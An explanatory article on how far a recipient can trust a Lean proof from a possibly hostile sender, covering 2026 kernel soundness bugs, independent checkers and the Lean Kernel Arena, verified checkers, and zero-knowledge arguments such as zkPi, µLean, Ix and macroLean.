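According to the postmortem, checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false disproof needed a different bug in each of two programs. This is right, but how much a second kernel helps depends on who wrote the proof. If an honest author hits a kernel bug by accident, the same file is unlikely to trigger an unrelated bug in nanoda, so nanoda will nearly always reject the proof. But an attacker can study both programs, find a bug in each, and write one file that exploits both.

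It is therefore a mistake to multiply two checkers' error rates when the sender may be hostile. If each checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million, both would accept the same faulty proof only once in a trillion, provided that their failures were independent and the proofs arrived at random. But a hostile sender chooses which proof to send, and if each checker has a bug and the two bugs can be combined in one file, the attack works every time. A second checker still makes the attack harder, because the sender needs two unrepaired bugs that can be combined, and a third checker makes it harder again.

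The recipient has some advantages too. Kumar's file passed only an outdated nanoda, so keeping every checker up to date would have caught it. Anyone who stores the exported proof can check it again after each new fix. The recipient can also use a checker that the sender could not have studied, such as one finished after the proof appeared. Something close to this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, announced in September 2026. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that community members had run the proof through checkers they had built themselves, and that it had passed.

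### A faulty cache and a shared mistake

The Collatz affair set off a wider search. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, dated 10 August 2026, list a dozen changes to the kernel. Some fixed soundness bugs, and others only added precautionary checks. Besides the Collatz bug, one of the repaired flaws could get past Comparator when it used only the official kernel. It concerned universe levels, the labels that say where a type sits in Lean's hierarchy of types. The kernel did not account for the possibility that certain levels could be the level of propositions.

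Another group of repairs followed on 21 August, and two of them show when a second checker helps and when it doesn't. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026) credit Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with reporting the first bug, using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then used the bug to construct two different proofs of False.

This bug involved the way the kernel stores equalities. While checking a proof, the kernel must constantly test whether two expressions are equal by definition, as 1 + 0 and 1 are. In Lean's logic this relation is transitive, meaning that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. The kernel's test is weaker because, although it never declares two expressions equal without justification, it sometimes misses an equality that holds. It could therefore confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but return "no" when comparing A and C directly.

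To save time, the kernel stored its successful comparisons by grouping equal expressions. Once A and B were in a group with C, the answer for A and C changed from "no" to "yes". Either answer is defensible on its own, since the "yes" is correct and the "no" means only that the procedure found no justification. But the result now depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier.

It also depended on hashes. A hash is a short number computed from an expression so that a program can compare expressions quickly. If two expressions had different hashes, the kernel answered without looking in the groups. These hashes are not cryptographic, so they are not designed to withstand a deliberate search for collisions (different expressions with the same hash). *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a page on the Lean Kernel Arena (a public test site for Lean checkers), explains how an attacker could pad the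 expressions so that their hashes collide during one stage of the kernel's work but not during a later stage.

Both stages are part of constructing a recursor, the rule for reasoning by induction over an inductive type. For natural numbers, the recursor takes a starting value and a step function. The step function receives a number and the result already obtained for that number, which is the induction hypothesis. In the first stage, the kernel works out the recursor's type, which specifies the step function's arguments. In the second, it writes the rule for evaluating the recursor. With the collision in place, the kernel found an equality in the first stage that it missed in the second. As a result, the type specified four arguments for the step function, including the induction hypothesis, but the rule supplied three.

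An argument therefore ended up in the wrong position, and the attacker could use the mismatch to make a proposition evaluate to the type of truth values, which has two distinct elements. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so "true" and "false" became equal, which made False provable. The developers replaced the groups with a plain list of compared pairs, so earlier comparisons no longer affect later ones. The kernel now also rechecks every recursor it generates. Nanoda rejected both of OpenAI's exploits because it constructs recursors with its own code.

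The second bug, however, let a false proof through both the official kernel and nanoda. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise, someone could extract 0 from one proof and 1 from another proof of the same proposition, and conclude that 0 = 1. The kernel therefore tests whether an expression is a proof before it allows a field to be extracted. When the kernel couldn't simplify the relevant type far enough to tell, the test returned "not a proposition" instead of stopping with an error, so the kernel allowed the extraction. The developers believed that lean4lean did not have this bug, even though it is less independent than nanoda. The first repair also missed a copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the official kernel, which needed its own fix.

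| Flaw in the official kernel | Fixed in 2026 | Comparator with the official kernel alone | Adding nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque declarations (#14484) | 22 July | Not affected | Not needed |
| Unchecked phantom parameters (#14576) | 28 July | Accepts a false proof | Helps, but the Collatz file also exploited an older nanoda |
| Universe levels that may turn out to be the level of propositions | 10 August | Accepts a false proof | Catches it |
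| Equality answers that depend on earlier questions | 21 August | Accepts a false proof | Catches it |
| Faulty test for propositions | 21 August | Accepts a false proof | Did not catch it |

Two further repairs in August concerned software beneath the kernel. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in a 32-bit number, and an attacker could make the count overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The kernel might then use memory that the runtime had already released, which the attacker could exploit to prove False. Older versions of GMP, the library that Lean uses for large numbers, also gave wrong results in rare cases. Nanoda doesn't run on Lean's runtime, so the first fault could not affect it. Any checker that does its arithmetic without GMP would expose the second. A checker in another language helps protect against faults at this level even if its author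 copied the official kernel's logic line by line.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner started the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 to compare checkers on a common set of exported proofs. Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, counted five checkers in February and considered three of them serious, complete implementations: the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. Writing the tests had already exposed faults in nanoda and lean4lean.

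By late November, the Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, written in languages that include Fortran, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. It ran each one on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases for which either answer is acceptable. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support, and a crash or a timeout counts as declining. The arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, since that is the dangerous kind of error, and then by how many valid proofs they reject.

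Eleven of the 36 entries, including two versions of the official kernel, gave the expected answer on all 247 tests that have one. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof. The table shows the results for some of the entries and the time each took to check Mathlib, the largest valid test at 5.9 GB.

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected, of 97 | Valid proofs accepted, of 150 | Time for Mathlib |
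|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 97 | 150 | 63 seconds |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 (2 declined) | 16.0 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 (3 declined) | 144 (6 declined) | 17.0 minutes |
| Official kernel, version 4.35.0 | C++ | 97 | 150 | 33.7 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 | 143 (7 rejected) | 40.3 minutes |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 84 (2 accepted, 11 declined) | 116 (1 rejected, 33 declined) | Did not finish |

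The Arena calculates these times by counting the instructions a checker executes and assuming six billion per second. This makes results from different machines comparable but ignores any gain from running on several processors at once, which can be large. After Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, nanoda checked it in 28 minutes using 80 threads, as Xataka reported in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*.

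The speed of these programs removes the mathematician's main reason for using only one to check the stranger's file. Nano-lean checks all of Mathlib about 32 times faster than the official kernel, so a recipient could run several fast checkers in less time than the official kernel takes alone.

Passing every test in the Arena does not guarantee that a kernel is sound. In February, Breitner reported that the three serious kernels passed every test, although not all at the same time. By the end of August, people had found a way to make each of them accept a false proof. The tests cover only errors that somebody has thought of, and several of the current ones, such as the test for the equality cache, were added because an exploit had worked. Kernels can also reject valid proofs. Lean4lean rejects the Arena's "navier-stokes-euler" test, which the official kernel and nanoda accept. A recipient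 who ran only lean4lean would have turned away a valid proof, and one who ran all three would have had to find out which kernel was wrong.

### How independent are the checkers?

The thirty-six checkers are not all independent of one another. Fifteen of the entries share a name with at least one other entry. Kefir and kefir-wasm, for example, come from the same revision of the same code, and counting each such family once leaves 28. Less obviously, several checkers are forks, meaning they began as copies of an existing program. Nanoda is evidently a popular starting point, since the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes that newer checker as "Not a nanoda fork". Lean4lean is descended from the official kernel and, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, probably shares some of its bugs and is "not really an independent implementation".

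The test results hint that some checkers share a common ancestor. Only four of the 36 checkers accept a corner case called "large-elim-maybe-prop", and their names are con-ron, con-ron-stream, con-agua and con-leche. They are written in three different languages (Rust, assembly and Lean), so a recipient who chose among them for that reason would get less variety of logic than expected.

Programs with no known connection can also make the same mistake. Six checkers in five languages (nanoclo and its Fortran version, two variants of metalean, lazylean, and vow-lean-kernel) accept the invalid proof "rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested". It tests nested inductive types, which were also central to the Collatz affair. An AI agent wrote all of vow-lean-kernel, in a language intended for AI agents. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts",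 although it accepts two invalid proofs. As AI makes new checkers easy to produce, their number will become a poorer guide to how much protection they give.

A deeper reason to expect shared errors is that Lean has no complete written specification that an author could follow without consulting the official kernel. In January, nanoda accepted declarations labelled "theorem" whose statements were not propositions. Breitner conceded that nobody could prove False this way, but he wanted the checkers to agree, and he noted that there was little to go by except the official kernel's behaviour. Bailey added the check. Following the official kernel was harmless here, but an author who treats it as the definition of Lean may reproduce its errors too. Nanoda may have come to share the faulty test for propositions this way, though two programmers can also overlook the same unusual case independently.

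The Hindustan Times, in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, presented the existence of several kernels as a reason to trust the Riemann proof, because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. The events of August make this less certain. The range of checks is a better reason to trust that proof. Every kernel accepted the roughly 17 million lines of code, the proof used only the three standard axioms, and its statement relied on a definition already in Mathlib. To deliberately get a false proof accepted, someone would have needed a single construction that worked against all of those kernels, in a file that experts everywhere were about to examine.

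### Checkers that come with a proof

Carneiro names three ways to keep soundness bugs out of a proof assistant: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. He is sceptical of relying on tests because soundness bugs tend to occur in cases the developers never considered. Lean4lean is an attempt at the other two. It is a complete checker written in Lean, so one can state and prove theorems in Lean about what it does.

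This takes two steps. First, Carneiro defines Lean's logic as a mathematical object. Its central relation, Γ ⊢ e ≡ e′ : α, means that under the assumptions Γ, the expressions e and e′ are equal and have type α. An expression has type α when it is equal to itself at that type. A short list of rules determines when the relation holds. One rule is transitivity, which the kernel's equality test did not satisfy, and another makes any two proofs of the same proposition equal. The second step is to prove that each function in the checker follows these rules, so that whenever the checker reports that an expression has a certain type, the relation holds.

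The work is incomplete. Carneiro has proved basic properties of the relation and verified some representative functions, and in the process he found a soundness bug in the official kernel. The largest gap in the theory is inductive types. Lean4lean checks them in practice, but the formal theory doesn't yet specify what a valid inductive type declaration adds to the logic. The Collatz bug was in this unverified part, which explains how a partly verified checker could have it. Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent also no longer applies directly to Lean 4, because it predates nested inductive types and some equality rules for structures, though later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

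Con-leche, another checker written in Lean, has a proof of a different kind of property, that it accepts only consistent collections of declarations. No proof of False follows from a collection it accepts. This theorem rules out the whole class of errors described above, because a bug that allowed a proof of False would contradict it. Con-leche gives up some coverage in return. It declined nine of the Arena's tests, but it gave no wrong answers and took only about half as long as the official kernel to check Mathlib.

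*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) notes that a system's consistency is enough to guarantee the truth of any theorem it proves that a calculation would refute if it were false. Fermat's Last Theorem is one such theorem, and a known equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis has the same form. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture might need more than consistency, because it could be a proof that some number never reaches 1, and a consistent system could in principle prove that even if every number does reach 1.

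No theorem about a checker can remove the need for assumptions. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, proved in 1931, states that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and Lean's logic contains far more than enough. Suppose Lean, with no added assumptions, could prove that con-leche accepts every valid Lean proof and that nothing con-leche accepts leads to a contradiction. Lean would then have proved that no valid Lean proof ends in False, which means proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, this can happen only if Lean is inconsistent.

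A correctness theorem for a Lean checker must therefore either assume something beyond the logic it checks or cover only part of that logic. A natural way to restrict the theorem is to limit the number of universes. Each proof uses only finitely many, and for any fixed number, Lean can use a larger universe to build a model and so prove the smaller system consistent. But Lean cannot prove the general statement that the system is consistent for every number of universes. Proving that requires an added axiom, such as the existence of an even larger infinite cardinal.

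Set theorists would regard this as a modest addition, and it has little to do with the danger the mathematician faces. The bugs of 2026 came from missing checks, careless caching and overflowing counters, and none came from a doubtful axiom about infinite sets. A correctness proof replaces trust in thousands of lines of code with trust in one explicit assumption, which seems like an improvement.

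A verified checker still requires some trust. A Lean kernel has to check its correctness proof, and a bug in that kernel could let a faulty proof through. This is less worrying than checking the stranger's file, because the author of a checker normally has no wish to deceive, and anyone can run the proof through several other kernels. The theorem also describes the checker as a function in Lean's logic, whereas the recipient runs a compiled program. A compiler error, or a fault in Lean's runtime like the overflowing reference count, could make the program behave differently from the function. A verified checker written in Lean and an unverified one in Rust therefore protect against different faults, so it makes sense to run both.

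### The dispute over the size of the kernel

Paulson responded to the Collatz affair in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic. He acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find another tomorrow, but he criticized systems like Lean and Rocq for putting too much into the part that everyone has to trust. According to *What is the kernel?*, a Lean kernel must check the declarations of inductive types and generate their recursors, and it may also contain special code for numbers and text. In Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light, ordinary code outside the kernel constructs inductive types from simpler notions. A bug in that code can make the construction fail or produce the wrong type, but it can't produce a false theorem.

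Paulson also thinks Lean doesn't need the proof terms it stores. In *Why not just use Lean?* (Paulson, 2026), he points out that Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it keeps enormous objects whose contents make no difference to the logic. He prefers the LCF architecture that Isabelle took over from Milner.

De Moura instead relies on having several independent kernels. Lean's slides from June 2026 list four "and more", invite anyone to build another, and argue that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that one kernel alone would miss. After the Collatz affair, the Lean FRO promised to invest in hardening, testing and more independent checkers. De Moura wrote that such attacks are "going to keep happening" because AI systems are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels.

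These two defences partly conflict. An external checker needs a stored proof, which Milner's design discards. Without proof terms, nanoda could not have rejected OpenAI's exploits, and nobody could have put the Riemann proof through several kernels in the days after its release. Someone who receives an Isabelle proof can rerun the author's script, but normally only with Isabelle's own kernel. That is reasonable among colleagues but less attractive when the sender may be hostile. In 2022, Paulson wrote that designing a proof assistant around such threats "smacks of paranoia".

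The record does support Paulson on where bugs occur, though. The Collatz bug, the recursor mismatch and several of the smaller repairs in August all involved inductive types, which a smaller kernel would not contain. Adding more checkers does not solve this problem, because each has to implement the same complicated feature, which is easy to get wrong, as the six that accept the same bad nested type show.

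Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates inductive types into simpler forms, so that a checker can verify the result instead of trusting the kernel's construction. It caught both of OpenAI's exploits, passed all 247 tests in the Arena that have an expected answer, and took 36.0 minutes on Mathlib, about 7 per cent longer than the official kernel. It also keeps the proof terms, so other checkers can still read the same file.

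## Producing a cryptographic proof that a kernel accepted

All of these checkers need the exported proof. If the stranger keeps that file back, the mathematician has nothing to run them on, so the stranger must run a checker and prove that it accepted. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, a project report from a cryptography course at MIT, write the claim as a formula:

```
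∃ p, typecheck(T, p) = true
```

Here T is the theorem and p is a proof term. The formula means that, for some p, the checker returns "true" on T and p. T is public, and p is the witness, the data that makes the claim true and that the prover may keep secret.

`typecheck` refers to one particular program, including any bugs it has. In July 2026, a sender could in principle have produced a valid argument that Lean's official kernel had accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

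The formula expresses only that a proof term exists. The "knowledge" in the full name of SNARKs refers to a stronger guarantee, that whoever produced the argument had such a term. Someone who wants to buy a secret proof needs this guarantee, but existence would be enough for the mathematician, who only wants to know whether the conjecture holds.

A type checker is hard to express as equations. A circuit's shape is fixed before the input is known, but a checker follows references between expressions, unfolds definitions only when needed, and calls itself to a depth that depends on the proof. Engineers have tried designing a circuit for Lean's rules by hand, writing a new checker in a language made for cryptographic proofs, and running an existing checker inside a zkVM. The choice determines how much of Lean the cryptographic proof covers and whose checking code the recipient must trust.

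### A hand-made circuit: zkPi

Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) designed the circuit in *zkPi* by hand. ZK Podcast, which interviewed Ozdemir, calls zkPi the first zkSNARK (a zero-knowledge SNARK) for proofs expressed in Lean.

A kernel must work out for itself why a term has the claimed type. To check a function applied to an argument, it infers the function's input type and the argument's type, then decides whether the two are equal. It may have to unfold definitions in either type, in an order it must choose, and try something else if that fails. Encoding this in a circuit takes many equations, because they must cover every branch the kernel might take, including those it never takes for the given proof.

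zkPi leaves the search outside the circuit. The prover finds the derivation with ordinary software and supplies it as part of the witness. The derivation is a tree in which each node states that a term has a certain type, or that two expressions are equal, and names the rule that justifies this from the nodes beneath it. For the earlier example, 1 + 0 = 1, a simplified tree looks like this:

```
rfl : (1 + 0 = 1)                 a term keeps its type if the type is rewritten
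├─ rfl : (1 = 1)                  everything equals itself
└─ (1 = 1) ≡ (1 + 0 = 1)          equal parts make equal wholes
   └─ 1 ≡ 1 + 0                   definition of addition
```

The circuit only has to compare each node with its immediate children. Similarly, a circuit can take a square root from the prover and check it by squaring, which avoids the many steps needed to find the root.

Inventing a tree doesn't help a dishonest prover, because a node that doesn't follow from its children violates an equation. The argument establishes that a derivation exists under the rules zkPi's designers wrote into the circuit, which doesn't run a kernel. A mistake in those rules would be as dangerous as a kernel bug. However, because the circuit only checks finished derivations, it doesn't need shortcuts like the cache of equalities that made Lean's official kernel unsound.

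According to Wang and colleagues, zkPi leaves out several important features of Lean, including quotient types and η-reduction, the rule that a function f equals the function that takes x to f(x). Losing quotient types is more serious because Mathlib builds the real numbers with them, and Lean uses them to derive the principle that two functions with the same values are equal.

Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh reported that zkPi could handle 57.9 per cent of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1 per cent of those in Mathlib, taking at most 4.5 minutes on each. Its chances with the stranger's conjecture are probably lower, because the proof of a famous conjecture is longer than the proof of a typical library theorem.

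### A checker rewritten in Lurk: µLean

Extending a hand-made circuit to the rest of Lean would be slow, so Wang and colleagues wrote a checker in Lurk, a Lisp-like language that Amin, Burnham and colleagues designed for producing SNARKs. The programmer writes an ordinary-looking program, and Lurk handles the equations.

To keep the job manageable, the team checked a much smaller language than Lean, called µLean. It has functions, universes and a few built-in inductive types, such as the natural numbers, but no user-defined inductive types or quotients. The checker took only about 100 lines of Lean, which the team translated into Lurk. µLean can state Fermat's Last Theorem, but real Lean proofs use the missing features so heavily that the team judged automatic translation into µLean infeasible. Instead, they designed a new notation and re-proved some classic results from scratch, including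 the infinitude of the primes and the irrationality of √2.

About 300 lines of Lean code convert this notation into the nested list of numbers, without variable names, that the checker reads. As with Lean's exporter, nobody has to trust this code to convert a proof correctly. But the mathematician would have to restate the conjecture without Mathlib's definitions and trust the code to convert that statement into the right list of numbers.

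The exchange between the two parties starts with the recipient, who publishes a protocol that fixes the checker and the theorem statement. The prover then commits to a proof by hashing it together with a random key, which hides the proof but prevents the prover from switching to another one later. Finally, the prover produces a SNARK for this evaluation:

```
(check (open proof-hash) statement)  →  t
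```

The function `open` recovers the data behind a hash, and `t` is Lisp's word for "true". The recipient can't run this expression, because `open` works only on a computer that already holds the proof. The SNARK is evidence that the prover ran the expression and got `t`, and the recipient learns only the hash.

Anyone who accepts the SNARK is trusting the Lurk version of the checker. The team partly verified the Lean version but has not proved that the translation to Lurk is correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the translation could let a malicious prover "prove" any statement. To close this gap, they would have to describe Lurk's behaviour formally in Lean and prove that the two versions agree, and users would still have to trust that description.

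Lurk was the practical obstacle. It crashed repeatedly on more complicated proofs because of internal bugs, and it appears to keep the equivalent of the whole execution history in memory. The team wrote another version of the checker, designed to run in time proportional to the size of the proof. Even so, they couldn't generate a SNARK for the proof that √2 is irrational, which takes a paragraph in a textbook.

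### Ix and its several checkers

*Ix* is meant to cover all of Lean. Its developers wrote a language for this purpose, called Aiur. The Aiur compiler generates circuits for STARKs, a family of succinct arguments built mainly from hash functions. Aiur is a first-order functional language, so a program can't pass one function to another as an argument. This restriction makes programs easier to turn into circuits.

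Before checking anything, Ix translates Lean code into a format called ixon, which stores each declaration at an address computed by hashing its contents. The hash ignores the names of bound variables, so the functions x ↦ x + 1 and y ↦ y + 1 get the same address. Declarations refer to each other by address, so a theorem's address also fixes every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly. A sender who redefined the plus sign in one of those dependencies would change the theorem's address.

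Ix has more than one checker for ixon. The certified checker, derived from con-leche, runs on an ordinary computer and comes with the same kind of consistency theorem. The program behind the cryptographic argument is a different checker, the IxVM, and the developers say the theorem doesn't cover it.

| Part of Ix | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler from Lean to ixon | Translates the theorem and its proof | Proved correct |
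| Certified checker | Checks ixon on an ordinary computer | Proved to accept only consistent collections |
| IxVM | Checks ixon inside the argument | Tested, but outside both of these proofs |
| Aiur compiler and runtime | Turn the IxVM into circuits and run it | Have separate proofs, which rest on trusted parts of their own |
| STARK prover and verifier | Produce and check the argument | The recipient trusts the verifier and its cryptography |
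| Final small SNARK | Shrinks the result to a few hundred bytes | Planned |

A recipient of an Ix argument therefore can't rely on the theorem about the certified checker. The sender could run both programs, but the recipient would have to trust the sender's report of the certified checker's run. A recipient who had the ixon file could run the certified checker directly and would hardly need the argument.

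The IxVM's kernel began as a port of another checker, which the developers had written in Rust. *Aiur kernel* (arthurpaulino, 2026) describes how the port, completed in May, follows the Rust kernel module by module, with comments that point to the corresponding Rust code. Reviewers can easily compare the two, but a logical error in the Rust kernel would probably be in the port as well.

All 281 tests of the port passed. They included the Lean Kernel Arena's tutorial tests, except for two that the developers left out because their faults disappear before the declarations reach the Aiur kernel. One declaration uses the same universe parameter name twice, but ixon's nameless form removes the names. The other contains a malformed recursor rule, which an earlier stage replaces with a correct one.

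Two design choices in the port show how checking inside an argument differs from ordinary checking. The Rust kernel gives up on an expression after 10,000 simplification steps to avoid running forever. The Aiur kernel has no such limit, because a run that never ends produces no argument that could mislead anyone. The port's test program also has a switch that makes the kernel check only the target theorem and skip everything it depends on. Proving then takes much less computation, but the resulting argument would establish only that the theorem follows if all the earlier lemmas are correct.

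Memory was still a severe constraint in June. *ci: Add Aiur compile + typecheck benchmark workflow* (samuelburnham, 2026) chose seven declarations for Ix's automatic benchmarks that were light enough for a machine with 128 GB of memory, such as the commutativity of addition and the fact that every prime is at least 2. An attempt to prove a theorem about extracting part of two joined vectors ran out of memory before proving began. The Ix developers now use that theorem as their example of proving on a graphics processor (GPU), so the limit seems to have eased.

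The developers still label the whole repository "pre-alpha" and warn against using it for any purpose. They have yet to complete the last step, which would reduce the STARKs to a single 256-byte SNARK of a type called Groth16.

### An existing checker in a zkVM: macroLean

Wang and colleagues' second system, macroLean, runs the existing checker nanoda, which already handles all of Lean, inside a zkVM called SP1 instead of rewriting the checker. According to *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), SP1 is one of two production zkVMs built on RISC-V, a standard set of processor instructions, and it produces STARKs.

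*Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) describes how a zkVM produces an argument from a program. A compiler turns the source code into a table of instructions. An executor runs them and records the full history of the run in a second table, called the trace. If the trace satisfies all the equations that describe the processor, the prover can generate the argument.

For example, suppose an instruction adds registers 1 and 2 and stores the sum in register 3. The equations then require that, in the next row, register 3 holds that sum and the program position has advanced by one instruction. A run of a billion instructions must satisfy such conditions about a billion times, yet the verifier looks at only a small part of the data. This works because the prover must treat each column of the trace as values of a polynomial and commit to many more values of the same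 polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a single false entry in the trace changes the polynomial almost everywhere, and checks at a few random points will very probably expose it.

The prover's work grows with the number of instructions executed, so it helps to use a checker that executes fewer of them. Nanoda, which checks Mathlib much faster than the official kernel, suits this role. In a forum discussion (Bailey and Breitner, 2026), Bailey explained that Nanoda is faster because it has only one job and so can use simpler data structures and memory management.

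To produce an argument, macroLean goes through these steps:

1. Lean's exporter writes out the theorem, its proof and everything they depend on as text.
2. The host, an ordinary program on the prover's computer, converts the text into a compact binary file and computes the file's SHA-256 hash.
3. SP1 runs the guest, a version of nanoda compiled to RISC-V instructions, on that file and records the trace.
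4. SP1 generates a STARK showing that the guest ran correctly.
5. A second proof system, PlonK, turns the STARK into a SNARK of about 4 KB.

The recipient doesn't need to trust the host, which only prepares the input and manages the run. Everything that matters to soundness should happen in the guest.

To run nanoda in SP1, the team removed its launcher, since the host does that job, and the code that checks many declarations in parallel, since SP1 runs only one thread. The parallel code is useful on an ordinary machine, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* gives nanoda four threads. The team replaced the configuration file with fixed settings for security reasons. They also removed the routines that print expressions and moved the parsing of the exported text to the host, to save instructions in the guest.

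Wang and colleagues say that none of these changes weakens nanoda's ability to check proofs, which seems right, but two of them affect the recipient. A user who replays a proof with the full version of nanoda can have it print the theorem it has just checked, but the guest can't do this. And because the untrusted host now does the parsing, nothing in the argument connects the binary file to the text Lean exported. The recipient has to identify the theorem from the values the guest outputs.

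Each run gives the recipient three things:

- The verifying key is a hash of the guest program.
- The public values are `input_hash`, the hash of the binary file; `theorem_anchor`, which represents the theorem statement; and `num_declars`, the number of declarations in the file.
- The SNARK is the argument itself.

The resulting claim is rather indirect. The SNARK shows that a STARK verifier accepted a STARK. That STARK shows that the program with the given key ran without error on a file with the given hash, and that the file contained the given theorem and number of declarations. The claim is useful to the mathematician only if the key belongs to an honest copy of nanoda and the anchor belongs to the right conjecture.

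Wang and colleagues' claim that these outputs reveal nothing about the proof is slightly too strong. The file hashed to produce `input_hash` contains the proof, and the hash uses no random key, so anyone who guesses the proof can export it, hash it and compare the result. Nobody will guess a long and original proof, but the hash could confirm a guess if the proof is short or the recipient has already seen it elsewhere. µLean's commitment includes a random key, which prevents this test.

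### From a large STARK to a small SNARK

The STARK from step 4 is several megabytes because it contains many values from the committed polynomials, along with the hashes that prove they belong there. Checking a STARK is itself a computation, so the prover can send a smaller argument about that computation instead. SP1's developers wrote the STARK verifier as a PlonK circuit, which the prover uses to show that it has a STARK the verifier would accept. The recipient receives only this second argument, and the STARK becomes a witness that the prover can keep secret.

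This step makes the argument both small and zero-knowledge. Wang and colleagues label their results "with ZK" and "without ZK" for this reason, although someone who cares only about size would also want the step. It also requires the recipient to trust a second circuit and further cryptographic assumptions, including a trusted setup.

The PlonK circuit has 27.6 million equations regardless of the original proof's length, so compression takes about as long for a proof that addition is commutative as it would for a proof of a famous conjecture. The time to generate the STARK grows with the length of the checker's run and will make up most of the total time once the original proof is long enough.

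### What the benchmarks measured

Wang and colleagues tested both of their systems on three small theorems: a triple negation implies a single one (¬¬¬A → ¬A), adding zero on the left gives the same result as adding it on the right, and addition is commutative. For comparison, they timed Lean on each proof without any cryptography.

| Theorem | Method | Proving time | Verification time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
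| ¬¬¬A → ¬A | Lean alone | – | 1.2 ms | 3 KB |
| | µLean | 3.4 s | 930 ms | 3.1 MB |
| | macroLean, STARK | 11.88 s | 57.8 ms | 2.66 MB |
| | macroLean, compressed | 909.2 s | 291.92 ms | 4.05 KB |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | Lean alone | – | 2.3 ms | 58 KB |
| | µLean | 17.39 s | 602 ms | 3.3 MB |
| | macroLean, STARK | 104.66 s | 151.06 ms | 4.17 MB |
| | macroLean, compressed | 1,144.06 s | 274.22 ms | 4.04 KB |
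| n + m = m + n | Lean alone | – | 2.6 ms | 61 KB |
| | µLean | 66.91 s | 576 ms | 3.5 MB |
| | macroLean, STARK | 120.34 s | 134.74 ms | 5.62 MB |
| | macroLean, compressed | 957.10 s | 276.10 ms | 4.05 KB |

Compression made the STARKs roughly 650 to 1,400 times smaller and added about 14 to 17 minutes each time. The PlonK circuit never changes, so the variation in time presumably comes from the machine rather than the theorems. The final SNARK had nearly the same size and verification time in all three cases.

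For theorems this small, a recipient with the proof file would be better off replaying it. Lean checked each proof in under 3 milliseconds, while verifying the compressed SNARK took at least 100 times as long. The SNARK is about 14 or 15 times smaller than the Lean proofs of the two theorems about addition, but larger than the proof of the first theorem. Wang and colleagues conclude that, for now, the main advantage of their systems is secrecy.

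The µLean and macroLean results in the table are for different work, so they don't show which system is faster. µLean produced a zero-knowledge argument in about a minute or less each time, but its checker covers a fraction of Lean and read proofs that the team had written specially for it. For macroLean, the second theorem took almost as much work as the third, even though the second is a special case of the third. The two Lean files are almost the same size, which suggests that most of the work goes into the definitions that both theorems share.

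The team saw no barrier to larger theorems with macroLean apart from its speed. They suggested using GPUs or renting computing power from a network of provers, and replacing the general SHA-256 code with SP1's circuit for that function. They also suggested removing support for quotient types from nanoda, but this would bring back one of zkPi's main limitations.

### Splitting a large check into pieces

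The Ix developers are also trying the zkVM approach. *feat: Add SP1 and Zisk kernel proving backends* (samuelburnham, 2026), a draft the project had not yet merged, runs Ix's Rust kernel inside SP1 and another zkVM, Zisk. This avoids Aiur, and the recipient has to trust the Rust kernel, its compiler and the zkVM instead.

Memory limits how much a single argument can cover. The draft estimates that the prover needs about 45 GB plus 32 GB for every billion steps the guest executes, so even a machine with 256 GB can't handle much more than six billion steps at once. The draft therefore divides a large library into shards. Each shard's argument certifies certain declarations on the assumption that those in other shards are correct. Another program, also run in the zkVM, verifies these arguments, removes every assumption that another shard has certified, and produces one argument for the whole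 library.

Ixon's addresses prevent circular reasoning between shards. Otherwise, one shard could certify lemma A assuming lemma B, another could certify B assuming A, and both assumptions would disappear. The address of A is a hash of contents that include the address of B, so B can't also contain the address of A unless someone breaks the hash function.

In a test on a sorting algorithm with eight shards, the final step removed all 2,439 assumptions between shards. This took 2.5 seconds longer than combining the arguments without removing any. The developers can also reuse earlier arguments, which the combining program verifies again. After proving that addition is commutative, they could skip 34 of the 47 items needed to prove that multiplication is commutative.

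Each shard's argument also has a public value that records failures. A guest can run correctly and still report that the kernel rejected something, so a valid argument is not by itself evidence that the kernel accepted.

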